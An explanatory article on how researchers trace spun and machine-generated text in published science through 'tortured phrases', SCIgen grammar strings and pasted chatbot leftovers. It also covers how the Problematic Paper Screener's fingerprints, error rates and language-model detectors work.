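# Tracing machine-generated text in the scientific record by its leftover error phrases

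## What error phrases are and which software leaves them

An error phrase is distinctive wrong or out-of-place wording that software has left in a text. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, found published research papers with "counterfeit consciousness" instead of "artificial intelligence". Cabanac (2025), in *Problematic Paper Screener*, gives examples of papers with "bosom peril" instead of "breast cancer" and others with "As an AI language model, I cannot", the start of a chatbot's refusal. Computing's *AI-enabled fakery has 'infiltrated academic publishing' say researchers* reports that dozens of papers contain "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist.

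Almost nobody writes these strings on purpose, so they are easy to search for. How useful a match is depends on the question. A reader may want to know whether software rewrote a particular paper and whether the authors read the result. Researchers who want to know how much of a whole literature is machine-made have only a count of matches to work from.

A reader can often settle a single case by opening the paper. Besançon (2025), in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, quotes so many of these phrases that he expects automatic screening to flag his own essay, but a human checker would see at once why they are there. A raw count misses every document whose author removed the phrases, and it includes documents like Besançon's unless somebody excludes them. The same difficulty arises with pretraining corpora, the very large bodies of text from which language models first learn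 to predict words, because they contain millions of papers and web pages, errors included, and nobody reads them through.

### How a text spinner breaks a technical term

A text spinner is a program that rewrites text by swapping words for synonyms. Web spammers used spinners heavily to put hundreds of copies of one article on different sites, all linking to the page they were promoting. The copies had to look different because search engines penalise duplicates. For *DSpin*, Zhang, Wang and Voelker (2014) bought a popular spinner called The Best Spinner for $77 and reverse-engineered it.

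Each time it starts, the program downloads a synonym dictionary. In August 2013 the dictionary held 750,114 synonyms in 92,386 entries, or about eight per entry. The program looks up the words and short phrases in the input article and lists the alternatives in curly braces, so that "Home" becomes {Home|House|Residence|Household}. It then picks one item from each set of braces. The user can set how often this happens, from every word to one word in four, and can remove the original word from the braces so that a marked word has to change.

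The manual recommends changing at least one word in four, because duplicate checkers compare runs of four or more words and a change in every run defeats them. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, report that another spinner, SpinnerChief, also has a default of one word in four. When Zhang and colleagues spun a 482-word article at the one-in-four setting, the overlap with the original was 84%. It was 35% when the program could change every word and had to drop the original words.

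The spinner treats technical terms like any other words. In "signal to noise", the engineer's comparison of wanted signal with unwanted interference, it replaces "signal" with "flag" and "noise" with "clamor", and leaves "to" alone. Each swap is defensible by itself, since a flag can be a signal and clamor is a kind of noise. But the term's meaning depends on the whole expression, so "flag to clamor" is meaningless. Cabanac and colleagues named such substitutes for established terms "tortured phrases".

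Words missing from the dictionary stay unchanged. The statistical method "naïve Bayes" becomes "innocent Bayes" because the surname has no synonym. Abbreviations often stay the same too, even when they no longer match the words around them. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "World Exchange Association (WTO)". One paper that Cabanac and colleagues examined wrongly expanded CNN, short for convolutional neural network, into "Cable News Network". They could not tell whether a rewriting tool or a round trip through automatic translation had caused the error.

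The evidence linking ordinary tortured phrases to spinners is much stronger. Cabanac and colleagues typed the correct terms from their list into SpinBot, a free spinning website, and got the tortured versions back. This evidence is direct, but it comes only from outputs because SpinBot's owners publish no code.

### Why the same odd phrase comes back

"Random forest" is the name of a machine-learning method that pools the predictions of many decision trees. In the papers that Cabanac and colleagues collected, the replacements for its two words were:

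- for "random": arbitrary, irregular
- for "forest": backwoods, timberland, lush territory

Two synonyms for the first word and three for the second give six possible phrases, from "arbitrary backwoods" to "irregular lush territory". If the spinner can also leave either word unchanged, there are 3 × 4 = 12 combinations, one of which is the correct term. With eight synonyms per word, the average in The Best Spinner's dictionary, a two-word term would have 64 variants in which every word is replaced, and a three-word term would have 512.

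Suppose, generously, that one human author in 1,000 would write "arbitrary" for "random" in this term, and that the same share would write "timberland" for "forest". If the choices are independent, one author in a million would write "arbitrary timberland". A spinner that has to change both words, and picks evenly among the six phrases, would write it one time in six. These figures are invented, but the gap would still be large if they were badly wrong. With one author in 100 for each word, the human chance would be only one in 10,000.

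Independence is the weak assumption here, because an author who likes to vary wording might well use a thesaurus to change both words, and a writer who met the phrase in an earlier paper might copy it whole. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases* lists some similar defences that Cabanac has met from authors, including that the phrases already exist in the literature and that they reflect regional or personal style. Besançon responds to the related idea that poor English explains the phrases by saying that non-native speakers may write clumsy sentences but tend to know the standard terms of their own field. That seems right for "arbitrary timberland", which nobody would learn from a machine-learning textbook. It is less convincing for "enormous information" in place of "big data", and Cabanac and colleagues accept that this wording is legitimate in some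 contexts.

The same arithmetic explains why the phrase recurs. If 600 papers mention random forests and their authors all run the text through a spinner with these six outcomes, each variant should turn up about 100 times. Real spinners may not choose evenly, but their users draw on the same small stock of words. Every copy of The Best Spinner downloads the same dictionary, and Zhang and colleagues found that 94% of the words were unchanged between two versions 138 days apart. Wahle and colleagues note that SpinBot's engine also runs other paraphrasing sites, so people who believe they are using different services may be using the same one. Cabanac and colleagues fed SpinBot the proverb "The road to hell is paved with good intentions" and printed five outputs. One was unaltered. The other four all replaced "road" with "way", "paved" with "cleared" and "intentions" with "goals", and differed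 only in the choice between "damnation" and "hellfire" and in the adjective before "goals".

So a phrase that someone notices in one paper can serve as a search pattern, or fingerprint, for finding other papers, even ones by unrelated authors. The papers were probably produced with the same tool, but they need not have come from the same seller.

### SCIgen and its grammar

SCIgen generates random computer-science papers, complete with graphs and citations, without needing a source article. Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn, wrote it in a week or two between class projects, according to MIT News. Its aim is amusement rather than coherence, according to MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen* page, which suggests sending the output to conferences with doubtful standards. One such conference accepted a SCIgen paper in 2005.

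The program runs on a context-free grammar, a set of rules that replace placeholders with text or further placeholders until none remain. A probabilistic grammar assigns each rule a probability. *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature* (Labbé, Labbé and Portet, 2016) illustrates this with a toy imitation of Churchill. The starting placeholder, a clause, has a 1/4 probability of becoming "We shall [verb] in the [place]" and ending the sentence. Otherwise the grammar adds another clause, sometimes with a second place. The verb and the place are each chosen from six equally likely options, so the sentence "We shall dance in the air" has probability 1/4 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/144.

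SCIgen does the same with scientific jargon. One of its opening templates is "Many [people] would agree that, had it not been for [noun]". The program fills the slots from lists, producing text that is mostly grammatical but meaningless.

SCIgen uses correct technical terms, so a search for mangled terms would miss its text. But it repeats the hand-written prose around the slots in its grammar. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*, search for strings taken straight from that grammar, such as "though many skeptics said it couldn't be done". The repetition also lowers the number of different words, which Labbé and colleagues found to average 1,539 in 10,000 words of SCIgen text, compared with 2,178 in real computer-science papers.

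### Pasted replies and misread pages

A chatbot such as ChatGPT usually gets the terminology and grammar right, but error phrases remain when the user copies too much. A chatbot's output is written as a reply, so the useful text may be surrounded by a greeting, a refusal or a warning about how recent its information is. Besançon lists "as of my last knowledge update in" among the strings found in published papers, along with "regenerate response", once the label of a button on ChatGPT's web page.

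These chatbot leftovers are strong evidence that someone pasted text from a chatbot and that no author, reviewer or editor caught it. They are weak evidence about the rest of the paper, because that person may have asked the chatbot to polish one paragraph or to write the whole text. Some publishers also allow AI help if authors disclose it. Leftovers are very easy to delete, so a search for them misses papers whose authors removed them.

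Scanning and translation can accidentally create new terms. Software that turns a page image into text can read straight across two columns and join words that were not next to each other. A translation can go wrong on a single word that has two meanings or is spelled almost like another word. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is the best-known term of this kind.

A scanning error may happen once, on one page, and then spread by copying. Fifty papers that share the error may all have got it from that page, perhaps through a language model that learned the term from digitised text. An error preserved and reproduced in this way is called a digital fossil. A spinner, by contrast, produces "arbitrary timberland" anew each time someone runs it, so fifty papers with that phrase may represent fifty uses of the tool.

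### From SCIgen to chatbots

SCIgen papers began as jokes but fairly quickly became a publishing problem. In 2014 leading publishers withdrew more than 120 of them. Cabanac and Labbé (2021) later searched systematically and found 243 from 19 publishers, as reported in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*. Publishers had formally retracted 12 of these and silently removed 34, but were still offering the other 197 without any warning.

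SCIgen papers are very rare on both available estimates. Cabanac and Labbé put the figure at 75 per million papers in information and computing sciences. Cabanac and colleagues cite the same research for 4.29 per million papers, with no restriction to a field. The rates differ because the denominators differ. A count of 243 SCIgen papers gives the first rate if there are roughly 3 million computing papers, and the second if there are roughly 57 million papers overall.

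Tortured phrases were far more common. Cabanac and colleagues named them in July 2021, after searching for 30 of them in Dimensions, a full-text index of scholarly publications. Early searches suggested that several thousand papers were affected. The Problematic Paper Screener, the public tool that now runs these searches, had flagged 2,225 papers by October 2021. In *Decontamination of the scientific literature*, Cabanac (2022) counts 1,823 of them as cases of tortured phrases. Volunteers had discussed 602 of the flagged papers on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published articles.

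Many investigators take tortured phrases as a sign of paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality papers, or authorship on them. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites an analysis of 53,000 manuscripts submitted to six publishers, in which the suspect share ranged from 2% to 46% depending on the journal. A mill that copies old papers can use a spinner to reword them. Cabanac and colleagues suspected that a mill had produced part of their sample, because the papers had the same section structure and diagram colours. But anyone can use SpinBot for free, so a tortured phrase alone is not enough to tell a mill's customer from a lone plagiarist.

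Leftover chatbot phrases followed from 2023 on, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* searched several paper databases for "as of my last knowledge update" and found it only once in 2020, before the public had such chatbots.

### Measuring how good a search is

Three measures describe the errors of any such search. Suppose a collection holds 100,000 papers, and authors ran 1,000 of them through a spinner. A search for tortured phrases gives these invented results:

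| | Spun | Not spun | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 98,800 | 99,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged papers that are spun, here 600 of 800, or 75%. Recall, which some fields call sensitivity, is the share of spun papers that the search finds, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of papers without spinning that the search flags, here 200 of 99,000, or about 0.2%.

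The false-positive rate is the share of unspun papers that a search wrongly flags. It is often confused with one minus precision, here 25%, which is the share of flagged papers that are unspun. The gap between the two grows as spun papers become rarer. If the same search, with the same recall and false-positive rate, covered 100,000 papers of which only 10 were spun, it would find 6 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 202 others, so precision would fall from 75% to 3%. Precision measured on a journal full of spun papers is therefore a poor guide to precision in a search of the whole web.

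It also matters whether a search counts papers or phrases. Cabanac and Labbé's SCIgen detector flags whole papers with a precision of 83.6%, so about one flag in six is wrong. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, built a detector for individual phrases that nobody had listed before. The detector flags phrases containing words to which a language model assigns a low probability in context. Its recall was 0.87 and its precision 0.61. It correctly flagged "width and profundity" and passed "breast cancer", but it also flagged the legitimate term "brain tumor" and missed "convoluted neural system".

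Martel and colleagues could calculate recall because the tortured phrases in their test sentences were already marked. Nobody has a complete list of the spun or generated papers in the published literature. Anyone can estimate precision by reading a sample of the flagged papers, but recall also depends on the papers the search missed. Labbé told Nature (2014) that he could not be sure he had spotted every SCIgen paper, because he could not automatically download all the papers in the publishers' subscription databases.

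## How the Problematic Paper Screener finds tortured phrases

The Problematic Paper Screener can find a tortured phrase only if somebody has already put it on the screener's list. People find most of these phrases by reading papers. Software then searches about 130 million articles for the several thousand phrases on the list, and people check the results.

### From an odd phrase to a public comment

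A reader who finds "profound learning" in a computer-science paper about neural networks with many layers can easily tell that the intended term is "deep learning". Other phrases are harder to decode. Cabanac and colleagues worked out that "arbitrary get right of passage to" stood for "random access" and that "subterranean insect province" stood for "ant colony", a term that appears in computing because ants inspired a family of search algorithms.

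Readers can submit a suspected tortured phrase through a feedback form or mention it on PubPeer, where the screener's administrators read every post for suggestions. According to the Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they add the most promising phrases, those with a low false-positive rate. "Profound learning" is prone to false positives on its own, because a teacher could write it without any help from software. *Mining tortured acronyms from the scientific literature*, by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, gives it as an example of an expression with several meanings. The catalogue entry for it requires that the paper also contain "deep learning".

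The phrase and its condition make up one fingerprint. The screener sends it to the Dimensions database. Cabanac chose Dimensions because programs can query its full text directly and because, according to Dimensions, few databases cover more of the literature. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* reports 3,517 papers for this fingerprint.

For each suspect paper, volunteers get a link to the text, the fingerprints found in it and any PubPeer discussion. They open the paper, decide whether it is "problematic" or "genuine", and report the problematic ones on PubPeer.

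This last step is slow. In October 2021, Cabanac and colleagues had 2,088 suspect papers of all kinds on their public list. Users had classified 744 as problematic but had not yet read the other 1,344. The catalogue then had 276 tortured phrases, a small fraction of its later size.

### How to write a fingerprint

The simplest fingerprints are exact strings, which match only the same words in the same order. Others combine strings with AND or NOT, or use a tilde (~) to allow a gap between words.

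| Fingerprint | What it matches | Intended term | Papers |
|---|---|---|---:|
| "image acknowledgment" | these two words together | image recognition | 9,768 |
| "bosom" AND "breast" | papers with both words, anywhere | breast | 13,118 |
| "magnetic cell separation" NOT "with MACS" | papers with the first string but without the second | magnetic-activated cell sorting | 5,902 |
| "gatherings clustering"~10 | both words within ten words of text | clustering | 5,651 |

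AND is useful for words that are normal in other subjects. A literary scholar may well write "bosom", so also requiring "breast" makes it more likely, though far from certain, that a match is a medical paper. But the fingerprint won't match a spun paper unless the correct term remains somewhere in it, perhaps in the title of a work it cites.

The NOT operator removes a known source of wrong hits. For example, the fingerprint "corvus corone", the Latin name of the carrion crow, may be a garbled version of "crow search algorithm". The administrators have put a question mark after that explanation, and they exclude papers containing one longer phrase that includes the name. The fingerprint still returns 4,621 papers, many of them presumably by researchers who study crows.

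The tilde catches variants with extra words in the middle. A fingerprint of the form "A B C"~5 finds papers in which the three words occur within a five-word window, so it matches both "A B C" and "A z B y C". In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues give the example "128 pieces"~5, where the correct term is "128 bits". This would find "128 or 256 pieces" in a spun paper on encryption, but also "128 carved wooden pieces" in a paper on antique chess sets.

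Even exact strings can match by accident, because the Dimensions index ignores punctuation. If a paper's last sentence ends with "image" and the next line is the heading "Acknowledgment", the first fingerprint in the table could match that text.

The administrators keep a separate "Suspect" list for weaker signs, such as typing errors, leftover error messages from Microsoft Word and some ambiguous phrases. "Enormous information" is on that list, while "huge information" is on the main list of tortured phrases. Both stand for "big data", so deciding which list a phrase belongs on is a matter of judgement.

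### Why a single match means little

According to the Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, updated in June 2026, the screener's public table lists only papers that match at least five tortured phrases, or at least one obvious phrase such as "sign to clamor". These papers make up 3% of the articles with at least one match.

Clausse and colleagues report 18,582 flagged documents in early 2025, and the count has since passed 20,000. If the 3% share also held in early 2025, roughly 620,000 articles had at least one match. The counts for individual fingerprints make that estimate believable. The most common fingerprint, "surface region" AND "surface area", returns 38,686 papers, about twice the number of flagged documents. The ten most common return 227,618 in total, counting a paper once for each fingerprint it matches.

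Many of these fingerprints are ordinary expressions in some other field. A spinner turns "neural network" into "brain organization", but neuroscientists often write about the organization of the brain. "Activity unit" is a wrong version of "action unit", a term from the study of facial expressions, but it is also a normal term for a measure of enzyme activity. One such match is almost no evidence that anybody used a spinner.

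Five matches are much less likely to occur by accident. If the estimate of 620,000 is right, about 1 in 210 of the 130 million articles has at least one match. If all these matches were accidental and independent, chance would produce about 1,500 papers with two matches, two or three papers with three, and almost certainly none with five. But matches are not fully independent, since a paper on "brain organization" may well mention "neural organization" too. Some papers written without a spinner may therefore reach five, but a spinner is usually the better explanation.

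*Guillaume Cabanac tracks fake science* (Hautemulle, 2022) describes an earlier threshold of two phrases from a list of 550, and reports that at least 98% of the papers above it were genuine cases of plagiarism. If the new phrases are as ambiguous as the old ones, a list 12 times as long gives a legitimate paper about 12 times as many chances of one accidental match and about 140 times as many chances of two. This is probably why the administrators now ask for five phrases.

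The stricter rule can miss papers in which only one paragraph was spun. That paragraph may contain only two or three tortured phrases, and the paper then stays out of the table unless one of them is obvious.

### How fast the catalogue has grown

| Date | Tortured phrases | Papers flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| May 2021 | 30 | |
| October 2021 | 276 | 1,694 |
| June 2022 | 550 | |
| Late 2023 | about 4,000 | 11,945 |
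| Early 2025 | 6,545 | 18,582 |
| May 2025 | over 7,000 | |

The phrase count for late 2023 comes from *Year after year*, a study of computer-science conferences that kept accepting such papers. Martel and colleagues, who report 11,945 papers for 13 October 2023, used a somewhat smaller collection of about 3,000 phrases in their detection experiment.

The right-hand column is a poor measure of how much spinning goes on, because the screener also flags old papers that contain a newly added phrase, and the threshold for displaying papers has changed. Of the 11,945 papers flagged by October 2023, only 1,278 were published that year.

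Hautemulle's figures are better for following the trend because they are based on the same list and threshold for every year of publication. In these figures, the number of papers with at least two tortured phrases rose from 416 in 2018 to 638 in 2019, 1,135 in 2020 and more than 1,500 in 2021. They could still exaggerate the rise if the volunteers collected phrases mostly from recent papers. The 2021 total was fewer than 3 in every 10,000 papers.

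### Finding new phrases by reading

Cabanac and colleagues found their first tortured phrases by chance and then used them to find more. Paraphrasing software rarely garbles only one term, so a paper found by searching for "profound learning" (deep learning) may also contain "discourse acknowledgement" (voice recognition). Someone adds this second phrase to the list, and the next search returns papers that contain it along with further tortured phrases.

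The method works well within a field but doesn't easily extend to others. Papers on neural networks, for example, mostly lead to more papers on neural networks. A reader also has to know a field's correct terms to notice that one is missing. By June 2022, about fifty volunteers, many of them researchers, were contributing phrases, and PubPeer users had added terms from the health sciences and other fields.

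Clausse and colleagues went through the screener's 6,545 fingerprints in early 2025 and found only 42 from the humanities and social sciences, such as "trickery in conduct" for "fraud". They then made more themselves instead of waiting for readers to find them.

Researchers took 135 abbreviations, with their full names, from two thesauri of social-science terms and ran them through SpinBot. After discarding the ones SpinBot left unchanged, they had 121 "tortured abbreviations", in which the full name no longer fits the letters. For example, SpinBot turned "Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)" into "Communities for infectious prevention and anticipation (CDC)". Abbreviations are convenient for finding tortured phrases because the letters still hint at the original term.

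The 121 new fingerprints matched 543 documents in Dimensions, and the 42 older ones matched another 107. Clausse and colleagues then removed dead links, wrong matches, paywalled papers and papers that were only about science and engineering. This left 26 problematic documents with between one and six fingerprints each, so some fall short of the screener's usual threshold of five.

The team also tried two smaller collections. They found one problematic article, with five tortured abbreviations, among 760 articles in an education journal. They then searched a German repository of 87,233 social-science documents for the known fingerprints and found no problematic documents. Next, they extracted every abbreviation in the repository and tested whether it matched its full name. The software labelled 9,322 cases as tortured. The researchers checked 5,048 of these by hand, and most were false alarms,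 such as the English name of a French institution followed by its French initials. They found five real cases, which brought the total to 32 documents.

The search found little for the amount of checking it took. It left out everything behind a paywall, so it can't show that spinning is rare in these fields. It also showed why their vocabulary is hard to screen. Clausse and colleagues at first thought that one of the terms "civil war" and "internal war" was a tortured version of the other, then found that both are genuine.

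An earlier tool from the same group looks for tortured phrases without a list of phrases, by comparing the letters of a bracketed abbreviation with the words before it. "Hidden Markov Model (HMM)" passes, while "Concealed Markov Display (HMM)" goes on to further checks. The group tested the tool on 75 papers containing 995 abbreviations, of which 366 were tortured. Recall was 0.93 and precision 0.62, and the work produced 185 new fingerprints. Spinners sometimes change the abbreviation too, as when "Support Vector Machine (SVM)" becomes "Bolster Vector Machine (BVM)", and the comparison then finds no mismatch.

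### Finding new phrases with a language model

Martel and colleagues wanted a method that would also work for terms without abbreviations. They started with the roughly 3,000 known phrases and a collection by Wahle and colleagues, which has about 200,000 paragraphs in both original and spun form. From this collection they extracted some 2,000 sentences with a known tortured phrase and 4,000 with the correct terms. The spun sentences could also contain unlisted tortured phrases, and correctly detecting one would be counted as an error. The team therefore annotated 100 sentences by hand, using glossaries, papers and specialist databases.

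The first approach used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The words in a correct term should be more alike than those in a tortured phrase, and the similarity score did average 0.29 for correct terms and 0.14 for tortured phrases. But the standard deviations, 0.20 and 0.16, were larger than the gap between the averages, so the score was little help in judging a single phrase.

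The better approach used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers to fill in missing words. The program hides one word of a sentence, and SciBERT predicts it from the words on both sides. In "we trained a random ___ classifier", the model should give "forest" a high probability and "timberland" almost none.

The researchers tried three ways of turning the prediction into a score:

- **Probability** is how likely SciBERT considers the word that is really there.
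- **Rank** is the position of that word when SciBERT's guesses are in order of probability.
- **Entropy** measures how widely SciBERT spreads its guesses. It is zero if the model is certain of one word, 1 bit if two words are equally likely, and about 10 bits if 1,000 are.

Entropy is the least direct of the three because it does not take into account the word actually used. It can reveal a tortured phrase only when the odd words nearby make the missing word harder to predict.

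For each score, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated tortured words from normal ones. They then counted a whole noun phrase as tortured if the detector flagged any word in it. The table compares counting by word with counting by phrase.

| Score | Precision, single words | Recall, single words | Precision, noun phrases | Recall, noun phrases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.614 | 0.873 |
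| Rank | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.615 | 0.867 |
| Entropy | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.589 | 0.873 |

Spreading caught "width and profundity", of which the detector had flagged only "profundity". It also caused the false alarm over "brain tumor", where the detector had wrongly flagged "brain".

These figures measure how well the method discovers phrases. A precision of 0.61 means that about four in ten of the proposed phrases are legitimate, which is acceptable in a list for an expert to sort through. Each phrase the expert approves is added to thousands of other fingerprints, and a paper normally has to match five. Using the detector to accuse authors directly would bypass both the expert review and the five-match requirement.

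Precision would also be much lower on real papers, where tortured phrases are far rarer than in a collection that pairs every paragraph with a spun version. If the phrases were 100 times rarer, the same detector's precision would drop from 61% to about 1.5%.

### Newer detectors

Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), in *Utilisation de modèles de langue pour la détection automatique d'expressions torturées*, extended the masked-word idea. They compared eight language models, ten ways of combining the word scores, two kinds of score (probability and rank) and two units (single words and noun phrases). They tested the resulting 320 configurations on 130 pairs of sentences. They also gave large language models 50 pairs of paragraphs to interpret, with "convolutional neural network" in one version and "convolutional brain organization" in the other.

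Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, object that a fixed list will miss new synonyms and that a match doesn't identify the copied source. They try to recover the original term and the document it came from. Much like Martel's, their system starts by hiding words and averaging the log probabilities that SciBERT gives them. Genuine scientific terms most often scored around −4.5, a probability of about 1 in 90 per word if the logarithms are natural. The system flags anything below −8, or about 1 in 3,000. A threshold of −5 wrongly flagged "eigenvalue decomposition", and a threshold of −13 missed too many tortured phrases.

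The system then searches a reference collection for the document closest in meaning, and within that document for the closest sentence. It compares the flagged phrase with every run of one to five words in that sentence and proposes the best match. In one test, the phrase "malignant growth cell lines" scored −11.2, and the system restored "cancer" from a source sentence about "cancer cell lines".

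It did this for 71 of 300 test sentences (23.67%), while SciBERT without a source document restored none. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers supplied the right source document each time. One restoration they present as a success turned "synthetic cognition" into "intelligence demonstrated", which isn't an established term either.

The system will also discard some correct sources because of its similarity threshold. It rejects a source sentence whose similarity to the suspect sentence is below 0.45, but true pairs of original and spun text scored between 0.35 and 0.55. The system is more promising as an aid to investigators who already suspect a paper, because a matching source sentence is much better evidence of copying than an odd phrase.

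### Screening before publication

The screener covers only published literature and has no upload function. Publishers can check a manuscript by downloading the fingerprints and running them on their own systems. Clausse and colleagues have also written a stand-alone version of the search that needs no Dimensions subscription.

In July 2025, Springer Nature launched a tool, built on the screener's public catalogue, that checks submissions to its journals and books for non-standard phrases. According to *Springer Nature expands its portfolio of research integrity tools* (2025), the company withdraws a submission if the tool finds "a number of" these phrases. The announcement does not give the number. The tool went through several rounds of testing across disciplines, which matters because a phrase that is absurd in computing may be normal in biology.

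The screener's administrators list a dozen publishers as users, including Elsevier, Wiley, IEEE, Sage, and Taylor & Francis. They cite a message about Wiley's manuscript-screening service as evidence for Wiley, and retraction notices for PLOS, AIP Publishing, and IOP Publishing. Retraction notices show that a publisher acted on published papers, but not that it screens new submissions. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP retracted nearly 100 more conference papers in 2026. Other publishers may get the fingerprints through shared services such as the STM Integrity Hub, which has used them since 2023.

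IEEE had started using the screener, but in 2025 Besançon still found 6,583 IEEE papers with tortured phrases. He had reported a few hundred of them on PubPeer, and most were still in print.

Because the catalogue is public, paper mills can download it and replace the listed phrases before submitting. Screening at submission also keeps some spun manuscripts out of the journals that use it. A fall in the number of newly published papers with known tortured phrases would therefore not necessarily mean that fewer authors were using spinners.

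## How often tortured-phrase screening is wrong

A paper can get onto the Problematic Paper Screener's list by mistake in three ways. The database may have joined words from two sentences into a phrase that isn't in the paper. The phrase may be in the paper but be a normal expression in its field, such as "brain organization" in neuroscience. Or paraphrasing software may have mangled the text of a paper whose results are sound.

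Anyone who opens the paper can see whether the phrase is there, but telling whether it is normal takes some knowledge of the field. Judging the results requires checking the data and methods, which a phrase search does not do. Each of these judgments needs its own error rate, and the most detailed figures so far mainly cover whether the phrase is there.

### The Hindawi benchmark

Clausse and colleagues presented these figures in 2025 at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on research into scientific publishing. They compared the screener with their stand-alone program, which searches for the same list of fingerprints using regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns. The screener queries Dimensions, so its results depend on how Dimensions has indexed each paper. The stand-alone program searches the text of each article directly, skipping the metadata, the reference list,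 and all figures and tables, including captions.

They ran the test on articles from Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley now owns. They chose the years 2020 to 2022, when the screener had flagged the most Hindawi articles, about 3,400. After removing duplicates, they found that 401 of these were missing from their copy of the Hindawi collection. Between them, the two searches flagged 3,371 articles in 139 journals. The stand-alone program flagged 2,455 of these, and the screener had also flagged 1,948 of those, so the searches agreed on 58% of the total. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

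| Flagged by | Articles |
|---|---:|
| Both searches | 1,948 |
| The stand-alone program only | 507 |
| The screener only | 916 |
| Total | 3,371 |

This is fairly poor agreement for two searches with the same list of phrases. To find out why, Clausse and colleagues examined the top 200 results:

- **100 true positives.** Both searches had found listed phrases in the same article.
- **48 false positives.** These came from the way Dimensions indexes special characters and figures, and from faulty queries by the screener.
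- **52 false negatives.** These came from problems in the fingerprint list, and from phrases in the figures, tables and references that the stand-alone program skips.

The false positives are errors by the screener and its database, while the false negatives seem to be mostly misses by the stand-alone program. If the screener flagged all 200 articles, as these causes suggest, then 152 of them contained a listed phrase, and the stand-alone program found it in 100 of those 152, or 66%.

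The 48 false positives are 24% of the 200 articles examined, but the share among the remaining 3,171 on the screener's list could be much higher or much lower. The 200 were the top results, not a random sample, and Clausse and colleagues do not explain how they ranked them.

The test also checked only the phrase matches, not whether the articles were honest. An article in which the screener matched a phrase wrongly may still be spun and contain phrases that nobody has listed. A "true positive" only means that both programs found a listed phrase, which could be a normal expression in that article. The 24% is also not a false-positive rate in the usual sense, because calculating one would require counting all the honest articles that neither search flagged.

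The benchmark probably includes many articles that the screener's public table would leave out. Clausse and colleagues say the Hindawi collection contains several hundred articles with tortured phrases, far fewer than 3,400. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles*, updated in September 2026, lists 857 flagged papers for Hindawi and 1,269 for Wiley, a total of only 2,126. Most of the 3,400 probably had fewer than the five matches normally needed to appear in the public table, which would explain the difference. A single wrong match is enough to produce a false positive among papers with so few matches, but not among papers with five.

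### How a legitimate paper comes to match

Some matches join words that do not belong together, as when Dimensions ignores the full stop between "image" and the heading "Acknowledgment". Symbols and text inside figures can presumably cause the same error.

Other matches are real but harmless, as when a geneticist writes about "the enormous information content of the genome".

Abbreviations cause a similar problem in the social sciences. Clausse and colleagues noticed that several articles had "phone" instead of "telephone" in "computer-assisted telephone interviewing (CATI)". This leaves the T without a matching word, the kind of mismatch that a search for tortured abbreviations looks for, but people who run surveys routinely say "phone". The team also had to clear "Hypothesis of Rational Expectations (REH)", where the author had only changed the order of the words.

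A typo can also produce a listed phrase. In 2022 the screener flagged a 2014 autism paper, by then cited more than 100 times, for "super vector machine". The correct term is "support-vector machine", a standard method for sorting data into classes. Magazinov checked the paper by hand and found no other suspicious phrase. According to The Transmitter's *‘Tainted kids,’ other odd phrases cropping up in autism studies*, several researchers thought the phrase was probably a typo.

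The screener had flagged six autism studies at that point. Cabanac had confirmed that two contained several tortured phrases, and nobody had yet read three others. The sixth was probably a false alarm, but the three papers checked are far too few to estimate an error rate.

Flagging only papers that contain several tortured phrases would remove the false positive caused by the typo, but it would still flag a paper like Besançon's essay, which quotes at least eight such phrases to discuss them.

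Reference lists can also cause false positives. If a spun paper has a tortured phrase in its title, every honest author who cites it copies the phrase. Leaving references out of the search prevents these errors, but it also caused some of the misses in the Hindawi test.

### Poor English and regional style

People on both sides agree that language difficulties explain some of the phrases. Tamara Welschot, who works on research integrity at Springer Nature, told The Transmitter that the phrases can show the authors were writing in a second language. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* treats the phrases as a generally accepted sign of fabrication, but acknowledges that non-native writers may have used a small portion of them legitimately.

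Science Editor gives the hypothetical example of a new environmental science researcher who doesn't know the English term "heavy metals" and puts the text through an online translator, which returns "substantial metals". The researcher assumes the term is correct, and neither the co-authors nor the reviewers notice. The paper then contains a tortured phrase even though nobody has copied or hidden anything.

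Besançon gives the usual reply, that researchers know the standard terms of their own field. Cabanac and colleagues add that authors who cite papers using the standard term have seen it in print, so it would be odd for them to replace it. This argument is weaker for a beginner who relies on a translator and has read little in English.

The phrases themselves are often better evidence than the author's background. A 2019 conference paper on big data in elections mentioned "Glove Romney", according to Times Higher Education's *Scientific sleuths use ‘tortured phrases’ to find research fraud* (2022). Mitt Romney ran for US president in 2012, and a mitt is a kind of glove. A writer with poor English is unlikely to replace a politician's first name with a synonym, but a program that looks up every word could easily do it.

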